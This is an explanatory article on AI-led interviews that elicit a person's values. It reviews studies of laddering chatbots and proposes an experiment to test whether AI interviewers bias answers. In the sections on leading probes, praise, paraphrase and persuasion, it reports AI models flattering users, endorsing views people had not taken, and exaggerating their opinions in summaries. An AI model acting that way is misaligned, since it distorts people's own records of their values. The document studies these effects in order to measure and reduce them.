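If each interviewer does 30 interviews and the correlation between answers given to the same interviewer (ρ) is 0.02, interviewer effects multiply the variance of the survey's average by 1 + 29 × 0.02 = 1.58. A survey of 600 people is then about as precise as one of 380 without these effects (600 / 1.58), and its margin of error is 26% wider than it would otherwise be.

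Olson and colleagues report that ρ, the correlation between answers given to the same interviewer, ranges from 0.001 to 0.20 or more, with median values typically below 0.02. Beullens and Loosveldt (2016), in *Interviewer Effects in the European Social Survey*, note much higher values in some countries. Part of the correlation may arise because one interviewer often covers one area, where neighbours may resemble each other anyway. Stefkovics and Ligeti, in *What types of survey questions are prone to interviewer effects?*, analysed 31,270 of these correlations from 28 countries and found that attitude questions and questions late in a survey were especially susceptible to interviewer effects. Questions about values are probably among the more susceptible too.

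The design effect describes a survey average, but ρ can also give a rough estimate of how much an interviewer shifts one person's score. If centred scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, as assumed earlier, and ρ is 0.02, an interviewer typically shifts a score by 0.8 × √0.02, or about 0.11 points. This is small compared with the typical error of 0.44 in a single score. Even if ρ is 0.10, the shift is about 0.25.

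This is reassuring about interviewers who read out a questionnaire, but less so about laddering, where they also write the questions and choose which answers to pursue. Also, ρ measures only differences between interviewers. If all of them prefer to hear about family, they will push every record toward family and ρ will stay at zero. The same problem arises when a single interviewer, human or AI, questions everyone.

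### What a printed questionnaire avoids

Giving Maya a printed questionnaire removes some of these influences but not others:

| Influence | Does it affect a printed questionnaire? |
|---|---|
| Leading probes and the choice of what to follow up | No, because nobody responds to her answers |
| Differences between interviewers | No, as long as she fills it in alone |
| Looking for reasons | Mostly not, if it asks only for ratings |
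| Wish for approval | Partly, because she may think about who will read it or want to think well of herself |
| Form of the answer, such as choosing or naming a price | Yes |
| Wording, order and the list of values | Yes |
| Accepting a wrong summary | Yes, if she later sees a report of her scores |

The influence of a questionnaire's wording partly cancels out when researchers compare people who all read the same questions, but not in a profile of one person. Maya gave low ratings to Schwartz's portraits of people who value wealth, but she might have rated a portrait of someone saving to buy a home much higher.

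Unlike a printed page, an interviewer can also clear up a misunderstanding. *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) cites several studies in which a more conversational style reduced bias in answers to complex questions. If Maya takes "security" to mean burglar alarms, an interviewer who is free to explain the question can correct her.

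## How well AI systems conduct these interviews

To ladder Maya's free evenings, an interviewer has to pick out what matters in each answer, ask why it matters to her, and notice when she has nothing to add. A printed form can't do this and a trained interviewer is expensive, so researchers began using chatbots even before language models could hold a conversation. A chatbot may interview Maya well and still sway her answers, and testing for that takes other experiments. Competence is easier to check, because anyone can read the transcript and see whether the chatbot followed up on what she said and how far up the ladder it got.

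### Laddering by fixed rules

Rietz's *Designing AI-Based Systems for Qualitative Data Collection and Analysis* (2021) describes Ladderbot, which conducts laddering interviews without a language model. It has 29 stock questions and prompts, many based on Reynolds and Gutman's advice to human interviewers. The respondent names three features of a product, and Ladderbot asks up to three times in a row why each one matters. It then tries three other approaches in random order, such as asking the respondent to imagine that the feature doesn't exist. Ladderbot can't recognise a value, so it moves on when it has used all its approaches or when the respondent types "stop".

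Rietz compared Ladderbot with an online form where people write one reason after another. One version of the form also drew the answers as a tree, as Ladderbot does. The 256 participants, most of them students in Germany, explained why they used three smartphone functions.

| | Form | Form with tree | Ladderbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 91 | 80 | 85 |
| Answers per person | 13.0 | 13.4 | 29.2 |
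| Words per answer | 6.2 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Minutes | 7.9 | 7.8 | 16.6 |

Compared with the two forms together, people gave Ladderbot 121% more answers, and their answers were 31.5% longer.

Much of this difference comes from the design. The form had room for only 21 answers, and people could stop after 12. Ladderbot kept asking questions unless people told it to stop, and its average of 29 answers exceeded the form's limit. It collected more answers mainly because people spent twice as long with it. They answered at nearly the same pace, about 1.7 times a minute on the form and 1.8 with Ladderbot.

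Ladderbot and the forms produced similar numbers of links leading to a value, 8.7 per person for Ladderbot and 8.3 for the forms. Rietz concludes that the forms more reliably produced ladders that end in values. The forms did yield more of these links in total, 1,423 compared with 739, but twice as many people had filled in a form. The larger difference was in links leading to a consequence, the middle step of a ladder, with 22.6 per person for Ladderbot and 9.1 for the forms. These figures are rough because one person coded all of Ladderbot's interviews and two others coded the forms.

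Interviewing Maya for nine more minutes might therefore bring up details like her commute or her father's call, but this experiment gives little reason to expect it to reveal more of her values.

### Stopping one answer too soon

LadderChat, by Hanschmann and colleagues, used a language model as the interviewer and asked people about smartwatches. Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell (2026), in *LadderTeam*, regard that work as preliminary support for AI-led laddering. Their own system, LadderTeam, puts more controls around the model. It interviews people about rough drawings of software screens. When someone makes a vague comment, such as "Something feels off", a human picks the phrase to explore, and the system offers four possible meanings to choose from. It then repeats five steps:

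1. A language model labels the latest answer as an attribute, a consequence or a value.
2. Ordinary program code checks whether the chain is complete, going round in circles or stuck. A complete chain has at least three steps and at least one answer of each kind.
3. A second language model, the judge, scores the last question and answer. It can tell the interviewer to change tactics or return to the subject.
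4. The interviewing model writes the next question.
5. The respondent answers.

In their interviews, Aithal and colleagues use "value" to mean a requirement that programmers can carry out, such as adding patients' height and weight to a table, which is narrower than a broad goal. With this definition, Maya's ladder might end at "keep calls to set nights", which leaves out her daughter.

In the main test, the researchers replaced the respondents with two scripts, one for a reluctant person and one for a terse person. A script gave a new answer only if the question built on the previous one, and otherwise repeated an unhelpful reply. Four language models each served as interviewer, with three ways of probing and three problem screens. The researchers ran every combination three times, for a total of 216 interviews (2 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3).

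Of these interviews, 214 (99.1%) reached an end point, but only 175 (81.0%) reached the script's final answer. At least 39 therefore ended normally without that answer, typically because the system had accepted a brief intermediate answer as the last one. The same could happen with Maya's second ladder. If the system labels "dinner with my daughter" as a value, then "short commute", "home by six" and the dinner make a complete chain of three steps, and the system would stop without asking what the dinners are for.

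When the AI systems probed for an attribute, a consequence and a value, as laddering does, they reached the final answer in 64 of 72 interviews. When they used 5-Whys, which involves asking why until a root cause is found, they reached it in 52. It seems to help if the system can tell what kind of answer is still missing. Model size seems to matter less. A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, small enough to run locally, reached the final answer in 49 of its 54 interviews, compared with 46 for GPT-5.5 and 42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

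Scripts give every model the same respondent, but they don't show whether the questions would annoy a real person. Aithal and colleagues note that GPT-5.5 achieved a perfect match through aggressive, repetitive questioning, which might have driven a real person away. A script also has one correct final answer. Nobody has such an answer for Maya, so the 81% doesn't measure how often the system would succeed with her. The interviewer can easily guard against stopping too early, though, by asking one more "why" after any answer that looks final.

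### Too few follow-ups, or too many

Without such controls, a language model may rarely probe. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, gave one of OpenAI's voice models an outline and a short instruction and had it interview 15 university students about their use of AI. Only 21 of its 428 turns (4.9%), or 1.4 per interview, asked for an example or more detail about something the student had said. Maya's first ladder alone took three "why" questions. Another 116 turns only acknowledged the answer, and students noticed how often the model told them something was interesting.

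The instruction also told the model to ask one question at a time. Of the 230 turns that contained a question, 66 (28.7%) contained more than one, and students often answered the first and ignored the rest. Zhang and colleagues counted these turns separately, so some may include further probes. But even if all 66 did, the total would be fewer than six probes per interview.

The lack of probing didn't make the students talk less. Their median answer was 18.4 words with the bot and 18.6 in a later conversation with a human researcher, although the two conversations covered different topics. Long answers, the main evidence for Ladderbot, are therefore a poor sign of good probing.

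*AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in a small comparison of five interviews by GPT-4 and six by students, all about politics and democracy. Two assistants checked every question and comment against the interviewing guidelines and counted an average of 72 violations per AI-led interview and 64 per student-led one.

GPT-4 and the students made different mistakes. GPT-4 accounted for 88% of the failures to follow up on a surprising or unclear answer, although it had asked suitable follow-ups in earlier tests with slightly different prompts. The students accounted for 94% of the violations of the active-listening rule, which required restating what the respondent had said. Respondents gave GPT-4 longer answers, averaging 52 words compared with 33 for the students, but coders rated those answers as slightly less specific.

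Eleven interviews are too few to settle whether GPT-4 or the students interviewed better, and the students had received only ten minutes of instruction. At most, the comparison suggests that GPT-4 did about as well as a beginner. It doesn't show how GPT-4 would compare with someone trained in laddering.

In a much larger test, reported in *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues, 2023), 399 people used one of three chatbots, two with language models and one with hard-coded questions. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a review of voice interviewers, reports that the language models probed too little to bring out personal examples or motives. It also describes one study in which GPT-4 drew less detailed feedback than a fixed list of follow-up questions, and two in which AI follow-ups led to deeper answers.

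The review recommends AI voice interviewers for projects where follow-up questions aren't crucial. That rules out laddering, which consists almost entirely of follow-up questions. Three of the review's four authors work for an interviewing company, so they had no obvious reason to understate the technology's abilities.

Most of this evidence comes from models released before the middle of 2025, and a newer model can make the opposite mistake. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a larger study with the same title as the 2025 comparison, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues first tried GPT-5 with prompts they had developed for GPT-4o. GPT-5 asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews lost focus and became far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. Anyone who changes the model behind an interviewer should therefore repeat the test interviews.

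Better instructions may not be enough, since the voice model did not follow even the simple rule to ask one question at a time. Zhang and colleagues suggest having software check, before the bot asks each question, whether it is a single question and whether it goes deeper into the previous answer. LadderTeam's judge already does something similar after each answer. Such checks take time, so Zhang and colleagues propose running them while the respondent is still talking.

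### Speaking or typing

The larger study by Wuttke and colleagues tested AI interviews about migration policy with people in Germany. The researchers randomly assigned 1,039 people to speak with the interviewer, type to it, or choose between the two. They could analyse only 571 interviews because some people dropped out, especially those assigned to speak, and the researchers couldn't match about a quarter of the interviews to the right survey answers.

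People who spoke used an average of 609 words, compared with 300 for those who typed, and usually finished sooner. Typed answers also got shorter after about the tenth exchange. A full laddering interview can easily run longer than ten exchanges, so Maya might put little thought into her last ladders if she had to type them all.

An assistant should let people either speak or type, because speaking doesn't suit everyone. Of those who spoke, 56% had no trouble giving answers, compared with 79% of those who typed, and most people given a choice typed.

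Most people who finished said the AI interview captured their views much better than a standard survey about migration. Many would still prefer the survey next time, particularly those who had typed their answers, probably because the survey took less effort. The study had no human interviewers, so it can't show whether a person would have done better.

People also gave relatively few reasons in these interviews. Claims and judgments made up just over half of their arguments, while causal explanations made up between 12% and 21%, depending on which party they supported. The interviewer followed an outline about migration and didn't use laddering, or repeated "why" questions, which would presumably bring out more reasons.

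Software also has to turn spoken answers into text, which introduces errors. Tirumala and colleagues cite word error rates of about 5% for the best systems in English, but 10.9% on average for live transcription. If errors are independent, the live rate gives a 60% chance of at least one mistake in the eight words "If I say I'll be home, I'm home" (1 − 0.891⁸). Most mistakes are harmless, but an assistant that stores Maya's exact words should let her check them. In the 2025 comparison, people could correct the transcript of each spoken answer before sending it.

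AI interviewers can also get the timing wrong. The bot in Zhang and colleagues' study sometimes interrupted students or paused so long that they weren't sure it was still working. It ended one interview while the student was still engaged.

Five of the 15 students felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was watching or judging them. But some also made less effort. One said, "I just didn't feel the need to delve deeper into all my answers." An interviewer that rarely probes is a poor match for people who elaborate less unless asked.

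The students' trust in the bot depended more on the stakes than on how well it talked. Several brought up job interviews unprompted, and some saw an AI interviewer as a sign that the employer didn't have time or didn't care. Maya may mind less, because her answers would help her own assistant help her, and the AI wouldn't be taking a person's place.

### Values cards and grids

An assistant can make little use of even a good interview without a record of it. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had a language model interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about how a chatbot should respond to divisive questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. The model asked participants what they pay attention to when they make such a choice. It then summarised each participant's answer in a record called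 a "values card", with a title and a short list of things to attend to, and the participant approved the wording.

A card for Maya might be titled "Keeping my word at home" and list the evenings she has promised to her daughter, how much notice a job gives of late work, and whether she could be called on any night. An assistant can look for these things in a job offer.

In the study, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. This figure doesn't measure how accurate each card was, because the process also combined everyone's cards into a shared map of which values people considered wiser. The participants' approval of the wording doesn't prove the cards were accurate either, because people readily accept wrong summaries.

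A language model that is good at laddering wouldn't necessarily be good at conducting a repertory grid interview. Ordinary software can choose the triads and do the arithmetic, so the model would have less to decide. Its main job would be to notice when a construct is too vague, as with "better / worse", and to find out which opposite Maya has in mind. A model that mistakes a brief answer for a complete one would probably fail at both.

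## Testing whether an AI interviewer distorts the answers

A transcript doesn't show what Maya would have said to a different interviewer. To find out whether an AI distorts answers, researchers have to compare answers from people who had different interviewers, and they need to know which parts of the interview to vary.

### Seven places where an answer can shift

An AI that interviews Maya, writes up her answers and reports back to her can change the record at seven points:

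| Point | A line from the AI | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | "Let's start with your family." | Her wish to buy a flat never comes up |
| Answer options | "Is it freedom, rest or family time?" | She picks "freedom" and stops looking for her own word |
| Wording of a probe | "How would the logistics job get in the way of that?" | The question assumes that it would |
| Praise or agreement | "Putting your daughter first is a wonderful choice." | She finds it harder to say that the salary tempts her |
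| Paraphrase | "So family always comes first for you." | She only said that she keeps her promises to be home |
| Coding | "Every child should be able to cycle safely: benevolence." | Her concern for everyone becomes concern for people close to her |
| Explanation | "You value free evenings because you fear losing control." | She adopts a reason she never gave |

A human interviewer could make all of these mistakes too. But researchers often have one person conduct an interview and another code it, whereas a single model may do both and then explain the result. A bias toward family over money, for example, can then affect all three steps.

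### Topics and the model's own leanings

Researchers can largely control the topics of an AI interviewer's opening questions. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), the interviewer asked ten opening questions, one for each of ten psychological domains fixed in its instructions. The wording varied from person to person, but the questions stayed similar in meaning. On a measure of that similarity, questions about the same domain averaged 0.61, compared with 0.34 for questions about different domains. The follow-ups are harder to control, because the model chose which three to five answers to pursue, based on whether they seemed unclear, inconsistent, emotional or characteristic of the person.

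That choice could reflect values the model picked up in training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 language models. They scored the models and about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on Schwartz's ten values. The models clustered together, mostly outside the range of the human groups. The two least similar countries were 0.484 apart on the researchers' measure of distance, and most models were further than that from even the country they most resembled. About 92% of the gap between models and countries came from differences in their averages, so little of it arose because one model's repeated answers vary less than a whole country's.

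A model's own answers don't show how it would interview Maya. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) is slightly more relevant because it examines the morals that models write for other people's stories. Those morals expressed security and benevolence more often than morals written by people did, and power, achievement and hedonism less often. An interviewer with the same leaning might ask Maya three questions about her daughter and none about the salary.

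### Answers the AI suggests

LadderTeam opens by offering respondents four possible meanings of a vague comment, which saves them effort but also supplies the wording. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already filtered the ideas they chose from. Maya could likewise agree that her free evenings give her freedom, rest and family time, and never get to "she can count on me."

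An AI's suggestions can also change what people think. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about social issues while an AI offered to complete their sentences with text that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the AI's position, and most of them had noticed neither the bias nor its influence. The same suggestions had less influence when shown as static text, so a chatbot's options may affect people more than a printed list would.

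According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, the shift also occurred in people who used none of the suggested text. A suggestion may therefore still distort Maya's answers even if she rejects it. The researchers deliberately biased these assistants, though, and an interviewer that offers a balanced set of options should have less effect.

### Leading probes, praise and agreement

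A follow-up question can build on a guess that Maya hasn't confirmed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) finds that when an AI chooses information to fit a person's hypothesis, the person becomes more confident in it without getting closer to the truth. Suppose Maya's first guess is that she wants free evenings to rest. If the interviewer then asks only about tiredness, she may become sure that rest is the reason.

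Language models also tend to agree with people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), models affirmed users' actions 47% more than people did on a set of open-ended questions. In another set of cases, models affirmed 51% of the actions that people had not. This tendency carries over to interviews, although the cases in the study were requests for advice and an interviewer has less reason to take sides.

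The voice bot that interviewed 15 students called one student's examples of AI at work "great examples" and added that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes," a position the student hadn't taken. Zhang and colleagues distinguish praising a person's contribution, which can keep the person talking, from endorsing a view the person hasn't settled on. The interviewer could tell Maya "Thanks, that example helps" instead of "wonderful choice."

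### Paraphrase, coding and explanation

The best evidence on paraphrase comes from a study of political opinions. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. One of three AI models then wrote a version from the person's rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the person edited it until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made the writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme.

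The writers could correct this, but they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. These writers may have noticed the differences and liked them, unlike people in the choice-blindness experiments, who accepted reversed answers. Maya might likewise approve "family always comes first for you" because it sounds better than what she said.

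*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which 36.3% of the chatbots' messages summarised what the user had said. The chatbots often rephrased and extended a user's remark and told the user that it had grand implications. The logs come from people in delusional spirals, so they don't show how often this happens with other users.

When models label text with values, their errors can run mostly in one direction. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, had 20 models label 1,000 short Russian texts with Schwartz's ten values. The models chose the expected label 68% of the time. They labeled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. They also mislabeled tradition as conformity far more often than the reverse.

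The task is also hard for people. Two human annotators agreed on the label for only 62% of the texts. But the models' errors go more often in one direction than the other, so a long interview would not even them out. If Maya made ten remarks about the welfare of people in general, a typical model from this study would file about three under concern for people close to her. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, would misfile eight. Many of the models were small, and larger ones may do better.

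In the month-long chat study by Yun and colleagues, one participant doubted his own rating after he read the model's fluent reason for a different one. Thirteen of the 20 participants left convinced that AI can understand human values, although 15 of the 20 had preferred the chart from their own questionnaire to the AI's. At least eight of the convinced participants must therefore have preferred the questionnaire chart.

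### What persuasion experiments add

AI persuasion experiments show how much a conversation can change people's views. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters. In text chats about British policies, the debaters raised people's agreement with a position by 8.3 points out of 100, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI was also over three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

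The AI's lead depended on how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. They conclude that AI wins by supplying more information more quickly.

Covert persuasion had much less effect in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. One version argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. In an earlier experiment in the study, participants discussed social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or weighed its pros and cons.

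| Treatment | Shift in standard deviations | Shift in support for a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |
| One conversation slanted in favour of social media | 0.168, and 0.101 three weeks later | Not applicable |

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income, and in eight weeks it never mentioned the subject to 40% of its users. Maya wouldn't have this protection in an interview, because every question would be about her values. The slanted conversation about social media is a better comparison, since the researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it.

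None of this shows that a neutral interviewer changes people's values. The persuasive chatbots had instructions to argue, and they relied on giving people information, which a question such as "Why does that matter to you?" doesn't do. Velez and colleagues also chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, whereas Maya has known for years that her daughter matters to her.

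The experiments suggest how large a shift to look for. The slanted conversation had an effect of 0.168 standard deviations, or about 0.13 points if centred scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, as assumed earlier. The typical error in a single score was 0.44 points, so nobody could detect such a shift in Maya's results alone, but it would be a consistent bias across the profiles of a million users.

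### What people tell a machine

An AI interviewer might also get more honest answers than a human one. Tirumala and colleagues review years of research on automated surveys suggesting that people are more forthcoming about sensitive subjects when no human is asking. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing subjects such as personal finances and crime with an AI as with a human. But people who dislike talking to an AI may have dropped out before reaching that question.

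One student who spoke English as a second language said the voice bot that interviewed them "didn't get confused." Human listeners sometimes look puzzled or impatient, and a respondent who notices may give a shorter or simpler answer.

But people still want to make a good impression when the interviewer is automated. Tirumala and colleagues cite a study by Rhim and colleagues in which people shared more personal information with more conversational chatbots, but also gave slightly more socially desirable answers. They also cite evidence that automated phone surveys with recorded questions produce more extreme positive answers than other methods. Maya might therefore admit in a plain text box that she wants to be well off, but tell a warm, chatty voice that she wants to be dependable.

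Greater openness also carries a risk. *Disclose with Care* (2026) warns that people may tell interview chatbots more than the questions require, and tests tools that let them edit their answers afterwards. If Maya mentions her brother's debts while explaining loyalty, she should be able to delete that detail and keep loyalty as one of her values.

AI interviewers are also easier to inspect than human ones. A researcher can give a model the same answer from Maya a hundred times and count how often it asks about her daughter and how often about the salary, which no human interviewer could replicate. Before their study began, Wuttke and colleagues had people impersonate difficult respondents and checked their AI interviewer's behaviour against a list of possible faults.

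These checks apply only to the model tested. In the study with hour-long interviews, the interviewer changed from DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V4 between two groups of participants because R1 was no longer available, although the instructions stayed the same.

### Why consistency can hide a bias

When human interviewers push answers in different directions, an analyst can detect it by comparing the answers each interviewer collected. This comparison can't detect a single AI interviewer that raises everyone's self-direction score by 0.3 points, because the shift creates no differences between respondents.

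The biased AI may even look more reliable than the human interviewers. Suppose people's scores would correlate at 0.80 between two sessions if interviewers had no effect. If differences between human interviewers account for 10% of the variation in scores, and everyone gets a new, randomly chosen interviewer the second time, the correlation falls to 0.72 (0.80 × 0.90). If an AI adds 0.3 to everyone's score in both sessions, the correlation stays at 0.80.

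An interviewer that tends to agree produces a different pattern, because the direction of its influence depends on what the respondent says first. If Maya starts by putting family ahead of work and Owen starts by putting work ahead of family, an agreeable interviewer may make both of them more extreme while leaving the average unchanged. To detect this, researchers have to check whether scores spread out and whether people move further in the direction of their first answers.

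### Designing the test

A randomised experiment could separate these effects from ordinary changes in people's answers:

1. Everyone fills in the PVQ-RR, Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, a week before the interview.
2. A computer randomly assigns them to five groups. Two groups talk to one AI model and two to another. For each model, one group gets a neutral interviewer and the other gets one with instructions to agree. The fifth group answers a fixed written questionnaire on the same topics, with no follow-ups.
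3. Everyone repeats the PVQ-RR straight after the interview and again four weeks later.
4. After the second PVQ-RR, a random half of each group reviews several summaries of their own answers, one of them false. The researchers record who accepts the false one, and then tell everyone which it was.
5. Human coders label the respondents' answers without knowing which group they came from. The researchers remove the interviewer's words first, since its style could give the group away.

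The neutral and agreeing versions of the interviewer should differ only in how much they agree. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is a model for this, because its agreeing, neutral and challenging chatbots had identical instructions about tone and format, and the researchers checked that each behaved as intended. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) can be used for that check, with ratings of uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In that study, people could easily tell chatbots designed to be more sycophantic from those designed to be less so.

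The researchers show false summaries after the second PVQ-RR because accepting one can change people's views. Only half of the participants see one, so they can check whether it affected the answers given four weeks later.

People in the fixed-questionnaire group will also give somewhat different PVQ-RR answers each time, which shows how much scores vary without an AI interviewer. Random assignment makes the groups similar to begin with, so if the two neutral models produce different average changes, the choice of model has affected the answers. If both models differ from the fixed questionnaire in the same way, they may share a bias, or their follow-ups may have helped people reflect. The researchers can then show people the disputed entries and what prompted each one, and ask which they still endorse.

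### How many people the test needs

To compare two groups of equal size, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between groups, measured in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a difference of 0.3, n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.09, or about 175 people per group. Five groups would need 875 people, which means recruiting about 1,100 if a fifth of them dropped out.

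| Difference to detect | In points on a centred score | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 standard deviations | 0.24 | 175 |
| 0.168, as with the slanted chatbot | 0.13 | 556 |
| 0.034, as with eight weeks of covert argument | 0.03 | About 13,600 |

Adjusting for each person's score before the interview reduces the number of people the test needs. If scores before and after the interview correlate at 0.7, the test needs only 51% as many people (1 − 0.7²), or about 90 per group to detect a difference of 0.3 and about 285 per group to detect a difference of 0.168.

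Testing all 19 values requires a larger sample, because some differences would otherwise look significant by chance. A standard correction divides the 5% significance level by 19, which raises the number of people needed to detect a difference of 0.3 from 175 to about 330 per group. A study needs fewer people if it tests only two or three values chosen in advance, such as security and power, where earlier research suggests a bias.

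A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove the interviewer neutral. With 175 people per group and no baseline, the margin of error is about 0.21 standard deviations either way. The slanted chatbot's effect was smaller than that, so the test could miss a similar one. The researchers should therefore decide beforehand how large a shift they would tolerate, and recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

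It is unclear whether anyone has run such a test on AI-led interviews about values. The three closest studies all leave important gaps. Velez and colleagues randomised a chatbot's slant and measured attitudes three weeks later, but the topic was social media. Wuttke and colleagues randomised whether people spoke or typed, but didn't compare different models. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,058 chatbot-led interviews for *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, but state that they weren't trying to validate chatbots as interviewers. Even that many interviews can't reveal a bias that affects all of them.

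### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The interviewer should get Maya's own words before the AI writes anything for her. In the study of political opinions, distortion averaged 10.5 points when the model had only a numerical rating. It fell to 6.0 when the model was asked to improve the person's full paragraph, and to 4.8 when asked to rewrite it. Because some distortion remained, the profile should store what Maya said as the record and keep any rewrite only for convenience.

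Leaving out suggested answers is also better than warning people about them. Warnings failed in the autocomplete experiments, whether they came before or after the suggestions. Röttger and colleagues told some writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, and those writers edited no more than the others. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports a similar failure for labels. One exception comes from *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, which finds that an AI persuades people less when they have been told it leans towards the opposing party. This warning works by making people distrust the AI, which would hardly help an interviewer that needs them to speak openly.

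Instructions to the model may not be enough either. Röttger and colleagues added 113 words telling the model to preserve the writer's stance and found no significant improvement. When they generated several drafts and automatically picked the one predicted to distort least, the exaggeration of people's stances fell by 55%, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's text to their own also fell, from 59% to 49%. A company that picks the summaries its users like best may therefore end up with the more distorted ones.

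Less direct evidence supports placing a quotation beside every inferred value. The quotations should make coding errors easier to spot. If Maya sees "benevolence" next to "Every child should be able to cycle safely," she can object that she meant all children, not just her own. But people who rarely edit a paragraph may not check quotations either. The experiment could test this by showing quotations to a random half of participants and counting how many in each half accept the false summary.

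A second interviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two models each misread universalism as benevolence 29.5% of the time, and their errors were independent, both would misread the same remark only 8.7% of the time (0.295²). If they always misread the same remarks, the second would catch none of the first's errors. Röttger and colleagues found that Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT distorted people's opinions in the same direction on nearly every measure. Chetvergov and colleagues found that models differed in which values they confused, but that models from different families were about as similar in their errors as models from the same family. Using another company's model therefore does not guarantee independent errors.

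A person who hasn't seen the first profile would be a better check, but using one for every user is expensive. For Maya, a short written form could do much of the same checking. A few days after the interview, she could describe in her own words what she would want from a job, and only then see the profile. If her answer includes the flat and the profile doesn't, the interviewer has missed something she cares about.

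## Using the elicited values in an assistant

Once Maya has checked her profile, the assistant could store it as her scores, a paragraph in her own words, a map of her ladders, or a vector that software has learned from her answers. Each form loses different information about her, and the choice determines what the assistant can do and whether she can find a mistake later.

### Four forms of value profile

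| Form | What the assistant can do with it | Can Maya read and correct it? | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on a fixed list | Compare values and sort options quickly | She can read them, but can't easily tell whether +0.80 is right | Reasons, people and conditions |
| Short text in her words | Read it before every reply | Yes, in a minute or two | Detail, and how much each value matters |
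| Map of ladders with quotations | Trace a preference to its reason and look for substitutes | Yes, though a full map takes longer to check | Priorities between ladders, and anything nobody asked about |
| Learned vector | Adjust a model's replies without a long prompt | No | Reasons, and any direct way to fix a mistake |

Developers may translate scores into words, because language models handle descriptions better than bare numbers. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) describes a method using cutoffs. On a five-point neuroticism scale, a score of 3.8 or more produces a description of an anxious person, and a score of 3.1 or less produces a description of a stable one. By a similar rule, Maya's +0.80 for dependability might become "being reliable matters a lot to her". This reads like something she said, but she only rated three portraits.

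Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much a short text loses. One language model read some of a person's ratings, such as which comments they found toxic, and described the values that might explain them. Another model predicted the person's remaining ratings from that description. The researchers compared its errors with those of models that had either the original ratings or no information about the person:

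share kept = (error with nothing − error with profile) / (error with nothing − error with ratings)

If the three errors were 1.00, 0.86 and 0.80, the profile would keep 0.14 of the 0.20 reduction in error, or 70%. The best profiles kept more than 70% on all four large datasets. These percentages are shares of what a model could learn from the ratings, which may be only a small part of what the person values.

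The profiles were also readable enough that a language model, given two profiles and two sets of predictions, matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time. So if Maya edited her profile, the predictions would probably change as she expected. But a model had guessed these values from ratings, and different values can lead to the same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues did not test whether people feel well represented by their profiles, and leave that to future work.

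Maya can't edit a learned vector like the one Xu and colleagues used, so it makes sense to keep the ladders and quotations as the main record. Software can generate a paragraph or a vector from them when needed, but it can't use a vector to recover what she said about her daughter.

### Does a profile predict what someone would choose?

Predicting what a user would do is different from finding out what she would endorse. If she often answers work messages at ten at night and wishes she didn't, an assistant that acted on perfect predictions of her behavior would answer them too. Most studies test prediction, usually of survey answers.

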